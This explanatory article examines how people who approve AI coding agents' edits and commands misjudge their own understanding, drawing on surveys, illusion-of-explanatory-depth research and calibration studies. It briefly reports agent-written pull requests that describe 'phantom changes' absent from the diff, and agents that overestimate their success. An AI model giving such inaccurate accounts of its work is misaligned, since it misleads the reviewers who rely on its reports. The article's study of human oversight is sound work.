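# Overconfidence of people who approve code and configuration changes proposed by AI

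## What a person approving an AI's change has to judge

A coding agent, such as Claude Code or GitHub Copilot, is an AI system that edits files, runs commands and uses other tools to complete a software task. In many workplaces, a person (the approver) reviews each proposed change or command and decides whether to allow it. Approvers are overconfident when they believe they understand a change better than they do, or when they are more confident in a decision than their track record warrants. This matters because an approver who wrongly believes they understand a change sees no reason to check it again.

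*Agents on a leash* (2026), a Stack Overflow poll of 1,100 developers and other working professionals, found that 59% used agents at work in late April, compared with 31% in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, and that 37% used them daily. It also found that 60% blocked agents from making system changes without approval, and 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on their own.

JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports much higher use for May to July, with 90% of professional developers using agents at work at least weekly and 68% daily. JetBrains, which sells programming tools, surveyed more than 15,000 developers and weighted the answers to match the worldwide developer population. The mix of jobs does not explain the gap, because full-stack developers in the April poll were also at 59%. A few months' growth, different questions and different samples probably all contributed. *The results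 of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) gives 66% from Stack Overflow's larger annual survey, but this does not settle the matter. The figure is a share of people who already use AI, and Our World in Data warns that the respondents are volunteers whom the site recruits mainly through its own channels. On any of these figures, approving an agent's work is now an ordinary part of a programmer's job.

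### One session, two kinds of approval

Suppose a developer runs a small online shop whose checkout wrongly adds sales tax to gift cards. The developer opens Claude Code in Manual mode, where the agent stops before most edits and commands, and asks for a fix.

Anthropic's documentation lists read-only commands that Claude Code runs without asking, such as those that list a folder, print a file or search for a word. The developer may never notice which files the agent opened and which it skipped. When the agent proposes an edit, the developer sees a diff, which shows the lines the change adds, removes or alters.

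After the edit, the agent shows a permission prompt, which asks the person to approve one action. Anthropic's example contains a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command `npm test`, and four choices: yes; yes, and don't ask again for commands of that form; yes, and switch to auto mode; no. The command runs whatever script the project has named "test", but the prompt doesn't show that script. Choosing "don't ask again" saves a rule for future sessions anywhere in that repository. The prompt has no deadline, but the agent waits for an answer, so time spent checking delays the task.

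When the tests pass, the agent bundles its edits into a pull request, a proposed set of code changes that someone can review before it joins the main code. The reviewer sees the whole diff and a description that the agent wrote. Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues (2026), in *Information Needs in Code Review*, point out that such a pull request often omits what the agent inspected, which alternatives failed, and the evidence for any claim that it checked the result. The agent's log holds much of this, but raw logs are often too long to read during a review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use agents and found that only 20% logged or audited what the agents did. The description can also be wrong. Estes and colleagues cite an analysis of 23,247 agent-written pull requests in which the most common inconsistency was the "phantom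 change", work that appears in the description but not in the diff.

It is hard to establish how long a person spends judging a change before approving it. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) gives figures only for agents' fixes to slow code. Half of the accepted fixes closed within 1.2 hours, and a quarter within about six minutes, while rejected fixes took a median of 24.3 hours. These times include waiting, so they don't measure how long anyone spent reading. Nobody may have read some of the quickly merged fixes, since research that Estes and colleagues cite found that most agent-written pull requests receive no review.

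Wu and colleagues distinguish code review from action approval. In code review, a colleague inspects a proposed code change in a pull request, usually after the agent has written it and before it joins the main code. In action approval, a developer at the prompt decides whether to let an agent do something it has not yet done. An action can do harm that leaves no trace in the code, such as when a command deletes data or a file read exposes a password. People who review code carefully are not always as careful about approving actions. A diff shown in a mid-session prompt falls between the two, because the approver inspects code but does so before the file changes.

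Tools vary in what they show the approver. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes agents that present a whole plan for approval, such as Devin, and others that request wider permissions, such as Codex and Gemini CLI. Anthropic's *Permission modes* explains that Claude Code also has an auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews actions in place of the person. By late 2026 most new interactive sessions started in that mode unless the user or their organisation had chosen otherwise. In auto mode, the shop's developer would see few prompts and would mostly be judging the finished diff.

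### Three questions behind a yes

A person who approves the gift-card fix may be judging whether it does what the developer asked, whether it does anything else, or whether they could explain how it works.

The approver can check whether the change does what the developer asked by putting a gift card in a test basket and looking at the total. Comparing output with requirements was the most common reviewing practice that Wu and colleagues recorded, reported by 63% of respondents. The comparison is harder for larger requests, and *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) lists determining whether a pull request meets its stated requirements completely and accurately as one of the critical challenges for reviewers.

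It is harder to test whether the change does anything else, because the approver does not know where to look. Suppose the agent also altered a shared function that rounds prices, because a test failed without that change. The diff shows the altered line but not the invoices and refunds that rely on the function. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 51% of the developers gave extra work of this sort as a reason for stepping in while an agent was working. When approving a command, the approver has to consider everything else it might affect.

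To say how the fix works, the approver has to explain in their own words, without looking at the agent's description, why these lines take the tax off gift cards and leave it on everything else. In the same survey, 53% of developers said they focused on understanding the approach behind a change, but nobody tested how well they had understood it.

An approver can answer one of these questions correctly without being able to answer the others. A test purchase shows what the fix does to one gift card and requires no understanding of the code. An approver could explain every altered line correctly and still not know that the invoices depend on the rounding. Success on an easy question may well make people more confident about a harder one, and a "Yes" button doesn't record which question they answered. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 48% of respondents described their attitude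 to AI output as "I trust it when I can easily verify the output". That rule is sensible if people can tell whether they have verified the output.

### Understanding was the hard part before AI

Reviewers had trouble understanding code even when people wrote all of it. Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, studied code review at Microsoft. They watched 17 developers and testers review code and interviewed them, sorted 570 review comments by hand, and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers. Difficulty with understanding came up in the interviews more clearly than any other difficulty, although the researchers had not planned to ask about it. When people complained about time or scheduling, the researchers could always trace the complaint back to trouble understanding the code.

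The review comments fit this account. Finding defects was the main reason for reviewing for 44% of the programmers, but only 14% of the comments were about defects, and most of those pointed out simple logic errors. Suggestions for tidier or more readable code made up 29%. The next largest group was questions and answers about what a change meant and why the author had made it. Bacchelli and Bird think defect comments were scarce mostly because of the understanding they require, since programmers rated finding defects as the purpose of review that needs the most understanding.

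About 91% of the programmers said that unfamiliar files took longer to review, and one added that even with the extra time, "understanding isn't very deep". Reviewers read the description, tried to run the code and sent emails, and 20% to 40% of the time they talked to the author in person. They mostly can't do that when an agent wrote the change, although the developer who set the task may be able to answer some questions.

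*Code Review Comprehension* (2025) calls comprehension the most important skill for reviewers and their greatest challenge. In a survey of agent users by Wu and colleagues, 59% found it very or extremely demanding to understand and review code they had not written.

The Microsoft study covers one company and one reviewing tool, and it shows that reviewers have difficulty understanding changes, not that they are overconfident. Reviewers who reported this difficulty in interviews knew that their understanding was incomplete, so the study would not have identified those who wrongly believed they understood a change.

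### Confidence and accuracy over ten changes

To find gaps that people have not noticed, a researcher has to compare what they believe with how they perform. Felt understanding is how well a person believes they understand a change. A researcher can ask them to rate it, then check the rating against their answers to questions about what the code does. Confidence in a decision is how likely the approver thinks the decision is to be right. It can differ from felt understanding, because someone may feel sure that a change is safe when the tests pass but have little idea how it works. Accuracy is the share of decisions that approve a sound change or reject a faulty one.

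In the invented example below, two approvers, Asha and Ben, review the same ten changes. They make the same decisions and differ only in how sure they feel.

| Change | In fact | Decision | Right? | Asha's confidence | Ben's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sound | Approve | Yes | 95% | 60% |
| 2 | Sound | Approve | Yes | 95% | 80% |
| 3 | Faulty | Reject | Yes | 90% | 70% |
| 4 | Sound | Approve | Yes | 95% | 75% |
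| 5 | Faulty | Approve | No | 85% | 80% |
| 6 | Sound | Approve | Yes | 95% | 65% |
| 7 | Faulty | Reject | Yes | 90% | 80% |
| 8 | Sound | Approve | Yes | 95% | 60% |
| 9 | Faulty | Approve | No | 80% | 75% |
| 10 | Sound | Reject | No | 80% | 55% |
| **Average** | | | **7 of 10** | **90%** | **70%** |

Asha and Ben are both right seven times out of ten. Asha's confidence averages 90%, which is 20 points too high, so she has poor calibration, the match between how confident a person is and how often they are right. Ben's confidence averages 70%, the same as his accuracy, so he is better calibrated on this measure.

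Ben does worse than Asha on discrimination of confidence, which is whether a person is more confident when right than when wrong. Asha's confidence averages about 94% on her right decisions and 82% on her mistakes. If she took a second look at every decision she felt less than 90% sure of, she would reopen only changes 5, 9 and 10, which are her three mistakes. Ben's confidence averages 70% on both. If he took a second look at every decision he felt less than 70% sure of, he would reopen changes 1, 6, 8 and 10. Three of those decisions were already right, and in the other he had rejected a sound change. Changes 5 and 9, which he wrongly approved, would still go through.

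Changes 5 and 9 are false approvals, meaning approvals of a change that is faulty or goes beyond what the developer asked. Two of the four faulty changes got past both approvers, which a score of 70% does not show. Estes and colleagues argue that accuracy alone can hide this failure, and approval of incorrect changes is the main measure in their planned experiment with reviewers of agents' pull requests. How much accuracy hides depends on the share of changes that are sound. If nine in ten are sound, someone who approves everything unread and reports 90% confidence each time has 90% accuracy and perfect calibration, but stops none of the faulty changes.

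## The illusion of explanatory depth

Asha and Ben rated how sure they were of each decision, but not how well they understood the code, which people can also misjudge. People tend to rate their grasp of how something works higher before they try to explain it than after. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported this tendency in *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002) and called it the illusion of explanatory depth. Psychologists have studied it mostly with household objects. For example, when people rate how well they understand a zipper, write down how it works and then rate their understanding again, the second rating is lower on average. If the same thing happens with diffs, approvers will often feel that they understand a change until they have to explain it, which a permission prompt doesn't require.

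### The 2002 procedure

Rozenblit and Keil ran several versions of one procedure. Two later papers adapt it and describe its steps: *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) and *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing* (Silk-Eglit and Kurtz, 2011).

1. Participants learn to use a 7-point scale from worked examples, one of them a crossbow. A rating of 1 means a shallow understanding and 7 an expert's.
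2. They rate how well they understand each of 48 items, such as a can opener or a zipper.
3. They write a step-by-step explanation of how four of the items work, with a chain of causes linking the steps, and rate those items again.
4. They answer a diagnostic question about each one, which they can only get right if they know the mechanism, and give another rating. For a hand-operated air pump, Silk-Eglit and Kurtz asked how pulling the handle makes air enter the chamber.
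5. They read a short explanation by an expert and, in its light, rate the understanding they had before reading it.
6. They rate how well they understand the item now.

People who use the scale sensibly should raise their last rating, since they have just learned something. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz measure the illusion by subtracting the first rating from the rating after the diagnostic question, because by then participants have tried to explain the item and been tested on it.

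Gaviria and Corredor cite a calculation from two of the 2002 studies showing that the average rating fell by about half a standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.49). Rozenblit and Keil also warned some participants that a test was coming. The warning made the drop smaller but "the illusion held", according to a passage from their paper quoted on the blog Skeptophilia.

They then repeated the procedure with other kinds of knowledge. Ratings fell much less for facts, such as the capitals of countries, and for narratives, such as film plots. Ratings for procedures, such as how to cook pasta, did not fall. This contrast is the main reason for treating the illusion as separate from general overconfidence. People notice when they can't name a capital, but they can feel that they understand how a lock works even when their idea of it leaves out half the parts.

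### A cache added to a slow function

Suppose the online shop with the gift-card fault also shows a delivery price at checkout. To get the price, a function sends the postcode and the parcel's weight to the courier's server and waits two seconds for an answer. The developer asks the agent to speed this up, and the agent proposes a cache, a store of earlier answers that the program can use again:

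```python
quotes = {}

def delivery_cost(postcode, weight):
    if postcode not in quotes:
        quotes[postcode] = ask_courier(postcode, weight)
    return quotes[postcode]
```

An approver who has to explain this cache might answer that it avoids repeated work, because the program queries the courier once and then reuses the answer. This functional account describes what the cache is for, and it would be equally true of a cache that worked properly. A mechanistic account explains how the parts produce the behaviour, and for a cache it has to cover the key, expiry and simultaneous access.

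The key is the label the program uses to store an answer and look it up again. In these lines, the key is only the postcode. If the first customer in a postcode orders a 1 kg parcel and the courier quotes £4, the next customer there also pays £4, even for a 20 kg parcel that the courier would price at £18. The key needs to include the weight.

Expiry is when a stored answer stops being valid. The agent set no expiry, so the answers last until the program restarts. If the courier raises its prices on Monday, the shop keeps charging last week's price for every postcode it has already looked up.

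Simultaneous access matters when two customers in a new postcode check out in the same second. No price is stored yet, so the shop sends both requests to the courier, and the later answer overwrites the earlier one. Because the faulty key omits the weight, everyone else in that postcode then pays whichever price happened to arrive last. If the key included the weight, two parcels of the same weight would normally get the same price, and the shop would only have wasted a request.

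A quick trial supports the functional account. The first call takes two seconds, the second is instant, and both return the same price. An approver who runs that trial has learned that the repeat call is faster, and might well rate their understanding at 6 out of 7 without having thought about the key. Writing out the steps (look up the postcode, find a price, return it) would give them a chance to notice that the weight is missing.

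### Why people overrate what they understand

The best-tested of the proposed causes of the illusion is that people mistake knowing what a thing does for knowing how it works. Zemla and Corral (2024), in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, think that everyday language encourages this mistake. Someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to pair a phone with a speaker wants to know which button to press, not how short-range radio works. Likewise, people who rate their understanding of a ballpoint pen may be rating how well they can use one.

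Zemla and Corral tested this on 329 students, who rated how well they understood 41 devices on a 7-point scale. Half saw photographs of the whole devices, and half saw photographs that showed the parts, such as a car with its engine exposed or a stapler in six pieces. Ratings averaged 5.37 for the whole devices and 4.22 for the exposed ones, and were lower for every exposed device except a spray bottle, which showed almost no difference. In a second experiment, without pictures, people who had answered true-or-false questions about mechanisms rated their understanding of devices lower than people who had answered questions about functions, although neither group received feedback. Neither result shows how much the participants understood, so the lower ratings may not be more accurate. But the average rating differed by more than a point depending on the photograph, so such ratings are a poor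 guide to what someone knows.

Rozenblit and Keil also suspected that people mistake the visible parts of a device for the whole mechanism. Their participants initially rated their understanding higher for devices with a larger share of visible parts, but those devices also tend to have fewer parts, so they may simply be easier to understand. Zemla and Corral avoided this problem by comparing ratings of the same device with and without its parts exposed, and exposing them lowered the ratings. Perhaps visible parts raise felt understanding when they look like the whole mechanism and lower it when they remind people how much else there is. This is a guess, and it doesn't settle whether a diff, which shows only part of the code, would raise or lower an approver's felt understanding.

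Lack of practice at explaining may also contribute to the illusion. Hardly anyone asks an adult to explain how a zipper works, so most people have no failed explanations to learn from. A partial understanding is also enough for most purposes. Zemla and Corral point out that people can ride a bicycle, spot a loose chain and look up a repair without fully understanding how a bicycle works. They cite a study in which most people, including many experts, could not correctly draw or identify where the pedals, chain and frame go. Procedures are different, because someone who can't cook pasta finds out when they try. If this account is right, programmers should judge their own understanding more accurately for code they have had to debug than for code they have only approved.

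People also seem to count other people's knowledge as their own. Zemla and Corral cite experiments in which participants felt they understood a phenomenon better after hearing that scientists understood it, and others in which access to the internet had a similar effect. Jones (2018) found the same in a study of how jurors interpret new information. Participants who heard that experts understood a supposed scientific finding well came to believe that they understood it too, though they had learned nothing more about it. An approver may make the same mistake when the agent that wrote the code can answer questions about it, though none of these studies involved such an agent.

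In earlier work, Gaviria and Corredor found that the illusion was larger for topics people think they ought to understand. Their 2024 experiment tested whether this depends on how much attention people can give to their first rating. After exclusions, 255 students rated how well they understood events in national history. Some rated events that are desirable to know about, and others rated events that are less desirable to know about. Half of the students gave their first ratings under time pressure and with a heavier memory load, remembering patterns of dots and syllables.

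Neither the topic nor the load had a direct effect on the illusion, so the earlier finding about desirable topics was not replicated. Students under heavy load did worse on the memory tasks, and in an exploratory analysis, those who did worse showed a larger illusion, while those who relied more on analytical thinking showed a smaller one. People who answer a prompt in the middle of other work might plausibly judge their own understanding less well, but because this pattern emerged after the main predictions had failed, it needs to be tested in a new experiment before anyone relies on it.

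### What else could make the ratings fall

Silk-Eglit and Kurtz suspected that participants interpret the question "how well do you understand it?" differently the second time they are asked. On this view, they first take it to be about what the device does, but after having to write an explanation of its mechanism, they take it to be about the mechanism. Both answers may therefore be accurate.

To test this, Silk-Eglit and Kurtz had 83 students rate their understanding of 15 objects and explain two of them, a zipper and a manual air pump. Some students received the original, general instruction, while the others were told to rate how deeply they understood the physical and mechanical workings. The specific instruction made the drop in ratings after explaining much smaller (d = 0.60 between groups). They report that it eliminated the illusion for the pump and reduced it for the zipper. With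 two objects and small groups, the size of the reduction is uncertain.

Zemla and Corral partly answer this by noting that participants in the classic procedure read a detailed mechanistic explanation of another device before they rate anything, so they have seen what kind of understanding the researchers mean. Anyone who still rates how well they know what a device is for, rather than how it works, is misjudging their own knowledge. The dispute matters less for approvers than for psychologists. An approver who feels they understand the cache because they know what it is for will overlook the missing weight whether the cause is a false belief or a vague question.

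*Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) reports three preregistered experiments. In the first, 240 people rated how well they understood six devices, explained one and then rated all six again. Ratings fell for all six devices, including the five they had not explained. The second experiment, with 327 people, added a comparison group who copied out a description of a room instead. Their ratings also fell, by about half as much as the explainers' did. The third, with 264 people, extended the items to snow, earthquakes, trade and immigration, and the overall pattern was the same. Among the exceptions, people who explained a speedometer on average rated their understanding of speedometers higher afterwards and their understanding of the other items lower.

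Some of the drop therefore comes from simply giving a second rating, so an experiment without a comparison group will exaggerate the effect of explaining. The rest looks more like a general loss of confidence than the discovery of a particular gap. Meyers and colleagues leave open whether people hold many separate illusions, which one failure exposes together, or are just overconfident in general. In either case, an approver who struggles to explain the cache may develop a healthy doubt but see no particular reason to check the key.

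Regression to the mean is a weaker objection to these results. Unusually high scores are partly due to luck, so the next score tends to be nearer the average. Ratings could therefore drop without any real change in confidence if people explained only the items they had rated highest. But Meyers and colleagues had everyone re-rate all six items, so ratings that began too high by luck would roughly balance those that began too low. They also randomly assigned people to explain or to copy, so regression can't account for the larger drop among the explainers.

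In a doctoral thesis, *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, Meyers (2024) re-examined the contrast between mechanisms and other kinds of knowledge. Common procedures again showed no illusion, but familiar film plots did, contrary to the 2002 result. When Meyers added procedures to the items in the earlier design, the illusion disappeared. People's ratings of an item such as a zipper evidently depend on what they are comparing it with, rather than on a fixed false belief about it, and the boundary between mechanisms and other knowledge is less firm than it seemed in 2002.

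A fall in ratings also doesn't show which rating was right. Meyers and colleagues suggest that a person's true knowledge may lie near the average of the two, but only a separate test of what people know could settle that.

### Whether expertise protects

Most of these participants were students or members of the public, but professional programmers may not do better with code. In *The Curse of Expertise*, Fisher and Keil (2016) found that more educated people accurately judged how well they could explain everyday topics, but overestimated how well they could explain the subject of their own college degree. Gaviria and Corredor mention object-oriented programming, a common way of organising code, as an example of such a subject. Fisher and Keil attribute the error to graduates not realising how much detail they have forgotten. This should be less of a problem for someone who works with caches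 every week than for someone who last studied them at university.

Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, expects junior programmers to be at greater risk, citing the Dunning-Kruger effect. People with little skill overestimate their ability because they need the same skill to judge their own work. Fisher and Keil's results with graduates suggest that senior programmers may have a different problem, which is that they remember once understanding something and assume they still do.

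The illusion affects scientists too. The philosopher Petri Ylikoski argued in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) that we should take seriously the possibility that it affects scientific thinking, because the sense of understanding often doesn't match actual understanding. Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026), in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, go further and say that scientists usually believe they understand more than they do, particularly when they have a model that predicts well. In one of their examples, Isaac Newton correctly calculated in the 1690s which of three dice outcomes was the most probable, but his explanation was wrong and would have given wrong answers to slightly different problems. Their essay relies on historical examples, so it doesn't show how common the error is. An approver who has tested the cache with two identical parcels is in much the same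 position as Newton, because the price is right but their reason for trusting it fails when the weight changes.

### From zippers to AI-written code

No experiment appears to have tested approvers of AI-written changes with the 2002 procedure. Applying the illusion to their work is an inference, and Spinellis presents it as one, writing that the effect "could well apply" to knowledge of algorithms, designs and architecture. He argues that programmers who work unaided on unfamiliar code have to understand it before they can make progress. Someone reviewing an AI-written change that has already passed its automated tests does not have to understand it first, and can accept it while mistakenly believing that they do.

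The inference might fail for two reasons. People in the zipper experiments explained devices from memory, while an approver has the code on the screen and can trace it line by line. Programmers also get corrections that zipper users don't, because code they have misunderstood sometimes breaks. On the other hand, programmers often name things after their function. An approver who sees the word "cache" can already tell what the new lines are for, which makes the easier question even easier to answer.

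*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. In the study, 35 students, academics and professional developers wrote one short piece of Java themselves and produced another with an AI chat assistant. They rated their understanding of each solution from 1 to 5, not knowing that a test would follow. The researchers then planted four errors in each solution and timed the participants as they searched for them.

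The ratings were informative, since each extra point was associated with about 20% less time per error found after the researchers controlled for differences such as coding skill. They were also high. Of the 33 people with usable ratings, 24 gave the top score to their own code and 17 gave it to the code they had produced with the assistant. Eighteen rated the two equally, although participants as a whole found 88.5% of the errors in their own code and 80% in the AI-assisted code. These averages don't show whether those 18 missed a real difference or did equally well on both.

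Balepur and colleagues found a similar match between confidence and performance in *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), a study in which 54 students built a website with either a coding agent or a chatbot. Students who felt they understood their code better scored higher on questions about it, and those who felt better able to extend it did better when they tried. The researchers concluded that people could generally predict their own performance.

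These two studies suggest that people's sense of how well they understand AI-assisted code has some value, but they don't show that it is accurate. A correlation means that people who feel they understand more tend to understand more, and it would be just as strong if everyone rated themselves two points too high. Asha's confidence was similarly useful but too high. Participants in both studies had also prompted for the code themselves, so they had more contact with it than someone approving an agent's finished diff.

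Neither study had participants explain their code between two ratings. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), participants worked on a task with GitHub Copilot and then explained the solution they had implemented. Graders marked each explanation against the code that the participant had committed. Adding a rating before and after the explanation, and a comparison group who rate twice without explaining, would make this a test of the illusion on AI-written code.

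## How well programmers' confidence matches their accuracy

Programmers who rate their understanding of code higher tend to do better when tested, but they may still be unable to tell which of their own decisions are wrong. Testing this requires several decisions from each person, a confidence rating for each decision, and a right answer to compare it with. Kaufman and colleagues (2026) did this with 86 Python programmers in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*.

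The programmers judged assertions, which are lines of code that stop a program with an error if a stated condition is false. A developer can use one to check the result of a function. Some researchers hope that approvers will one day read a few assertions instead of a whole AI-written change, but this would work only if approvers can tell good assertions from bad ones.

### An experiment with AI-written assertions

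Kaufman and colleagues used 26 short functions from HumanEval, OpenAI's set of exercises for testing AI models. Each function had one correct and one incorrect assertion, written by the older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for an earlier study. An assertion counted as incorrect if it raised an error on at least one right answer. Each assertion came in five versions, one without a comment and four with an English comment that described it exactly, left out a condition, added a condition, or both left one out and added one.

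Each participant judged ten of the resulting 260 items. They assumed that the function itself worked, decided whether the assertion was correct, and rated their confidence from 0 to 5. They also rated how fully the assertion captured what the function does. Two-thirds of the participants were professional developers.

Participants accepted 73.9% of the correct assertions but rejected only 49.0% of the incorrect ones, no better than chance. Their average confidence stayed between 3.98 and 4.14, whether the assertion was correct or incorrect and whether their answer was right or wrong.

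The programmers also took less time to accept an incorrect assertion (97 seconds on average) than to reject one (123 seconds). But they accepted correct assertions about as quickly (103 seconds), so they could not have used their speed to tell that they were making a mistake.

Accuracy was no better with a comment than without one, even when the comment was exact, although the researchers had predicted that comments would help. When a comment left out a condition, participants were less accurate than with an exact comment and more confident than with no comment (4.25 against 3.99). They were also less accurate than with no comment (54.3% against 62.7%), but the researchers call that difference anecdotal. Programming experience, Python skill, practice at writing assertions and use of AI tools did not predict accuracy.

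The researchers' preregistered predictions were about comments. They noticed the gap between correct and incorrect assertions early in the analysis and had not expected it to be so large, so the finding needs replication in a study designed to test it. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, however, because the odds of a right answer were nearly three times as high for correct assertions as for incorrect ones (p < 0.001).

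### An assertion that nine in ten accepted

The widest gap was for a function called `common`, which takes two lists and returns the elements that appear in both, sorted and without repeats. This is the incorrect assertion, with clearer variable names:

```python
assert result == sorted([x for x in first
                         if x in second and result.count(x) == 1])
```

The assertion computes the expected answer by keeping each element of the first list that also appears in the second list and appears exactly once in the result. It then compares this answer with the result.

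Suppose the first list is [1, 1, 2] and the second is [1, 4]. The function correctly returns [1]. The assertion keeps both 1s from the first list, because 1 is in the second list and appears once in the result. It then compares [1] with [1, 1] and raises an error.

The last condition appears to remove repeats, but it counts them in the result, which has none. Someone who compares the assertion with the description will therefore find a part that seems to match each of "sorted", "in both lists" and "without repeats". Neither of the two examples in the function's description has a repeat in the first list, so a participant who worked through both would not have seen the fault and would have had good reason to feel more confident.

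10% of participants caught this fault, while 92% accepted the correct assertion for the same function. The table gives acceptance rates for `common` and four other functions. The researchers chose the first three because participants' accuracy differed most between correct and incorrect assertions, and the last two because it differed least.

| Function | Accepted the correct assertion | Accepted the incorrect assertion |
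|---|---|---|
| `common` | 92% | 90% |
| `has_close_elements` | 77% | 82% |
| `match_parens` | 18% | 18% |
| `any_int` | 82% | 25% |
| `choose_num` | 61% | 40% |

For the first three functions, participants accepted the correct and incorrect assertions at nearly the same rate. They mostly accepted both assertions for `common` and mostly rejected both for `match_parens`, so they weren't trusting everything the AI wrote. Each percentage comes from only about 14 answers, and the researchers picked extreme cases, so the exact figures would probably change if the study were repeated.

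Kaufman and colleagues asked ten more programmers to think aloud while judging assertions for the five functions. The programmers compared each assertion with the function's description clause by clause, traced the assertion's logic, tried examples or went by intuition. Clause-by-clause comparison worked well for `any_int`, where one participant noticed that the assertion never required the numbers to be integers.

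Participants called an assertion incorrect in 29 cases. In 18 of these, they had tried an example that would make it fail, but in 14 of those 18 they were confirming a suspicion they already had. An assertion that looks fine, like the one for `common`, would not raise that suspicion. Participants used intuition for 12 of their 50 answers and got 7 of those 12 wrong.

The ten programmers who spoke aloud gave only 11 wrong answers, so they were right 78% of the time. The survey results for the same functions, with the same mix of correct and incorrect assertions, imply an accuracy of about 56%. Speaking aloud may have made the programmers more careful, but the presence of an observer or the exact comments they always saw could also explain the difference. Ten people is also a small sample.

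### Sensitivity and the lean towards accepting

A programmer may accept a faulty assertion because they can't tell it from a correct one, or because they accept anything that isn't obviously wrong. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse yes-or-no judgments, separates these two causes. It assumes that each assertion seems correct to the programmer to some degree, and that the programmer accepts it when that degree passes a threshold.

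The calculation uses the share of correct assertions that people accepted (H = 0.739) and the share of incorrect ones they accepted (F = 0.510). The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1.

- Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F) = 0.64 − 0.03 ≈ 0.6
- Lean: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)] = −½ (0.64 + 0.03) ≈ −0.33

A sensitivity of 0 means that people can't tell correct assertions from incorrect ones. Someone with no bias towards accepting or rejecting would be right 84% of the time at a sensitivity of 2, but only 62% of the time at 0.6. The negative value of c means that participants leaned towards accepting, by about a third of a standard deviation.

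Without that lean toward accepting assertions, participants would have accepted 62% of the correct assertions and rejected 62% of the incorrect ones. Their actual accuracy over both kinds was about 61%, so the lean hardly changed how often they were wrong, but it shifted some of their errors from rejecting correct assertions to accepting incorrect ones. These values come from pooled answers, and the results for `match_parens` show that the lean can reverse from one function to another.

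Leaning towards acceptance can be sensible when most changes are sound. About half of the assertions in the experiment were incorrect, but if nine in ten of an agent's changes are sound, an approver with a sensitivity (d′) of 0.6 who only wants to be right as often as possible should approve practically everything. The best threshold is ln((1 − p)/p)/d′, where p is the share of sound changes, and here it comes to about −3.6. An approver should be stricter when a false approval does more harm than a needless rejection.

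### What a rating of 4 out of 5 means

The simplest measure of overconfidence is average confidence minus accuracy, which for Asha was 20 points. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) applies the same measure to three AI agents, which succeeded on 22% to 35% of their tasks. All three overestimated their chances of success, so an agent's own estimate cannot replace an approver's judgment.

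*An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) lists the Brier score among the usual measures of calibration, but the score also reflects discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right decisions from wrong ones. The score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a right decision counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. Asha is overconfident, but she scores slightly better than Ben (0.204 to his 0.218) because her confidence drops when she is wrong. Ben would have scored slightly better, at 0.210, by saying 70% every time.

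Both measures need probabilities, which Kaufman and colleagues did not collect. If a confidence rating of 4 out of 5 meant 80%, their participants would have been overconfident by about 19 points. But a person who picks 4 may mean "fairly sure", and might say 65% if asked for a probability. In that case, the participants would have been overconfident by only about 4 points. The evidence for "overconfident" in the paper's title is therefore weaker than the evidence for "poor".

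The equal confidence in correct and incorrect assertions doesn't prove poor calibration either. Someone who approves every change, sound or faulty, with 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated if nine in ten are sound.

Participants were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. The average ratings differed by at most 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 5, so rechecking the answers they felt least sure of would have caught few of their errors. Comparing these averages doesn't require knowing what probability a rating of 4 stands for. The study therefore gives firmer evidence that participants' confidence did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones than of how overconfident they were, if at all.

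The study also leaves out much of an approver's work. The functions were short, and participants faced no consequences for mistakes and did not have to consider what else a change might affect. Kaufman and colleagues expect more complex code to make the problem worse. Newer models may make fewer errors than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did, but the remaining errors could be harder to spot.

### Confidence in an agent's finished code

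In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied a situation closer to an approver's. They had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. Participants had to run automated checks and were warned in the instructions that these covered only basic functionality. On two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the checks missed.

Participants fixed this hidden fault in 28 of 71 cases. After each task, they rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their solution met every requirement. They gave a 4 or 5 to 34 (79%) of the 43 solutions that still contained the fault. In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 when participants had fixed the fault and 4.12 when they had not. In the second round, the averages were 4.22 and 3.94.

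Most participants had checked something, which may be why they felt sure. In 65 of the 71 cases they did more than run the required checks, but in only 35 did they produce evidence that could reveal the fault. For instance, the agent's code for a billing task ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example didn't necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund did, because the balance should have been zero.

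Between rounds, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had done. The share of hidden faults they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, while their average confidence on those tasks hardly changed (4.17, then 4.09). Dissanayake and colleagues found no evidence of better calibration. The gap between confidence and accuracy may still have narrowed, but only because participants fixed more faults.

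Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful. Sixteen people fixed one hidden fault and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they fixed the fault. The ratings were useful only for comparing the same person's tasks, because people who generally gave high ratings did not check more thoroughly than those who gave low ones.

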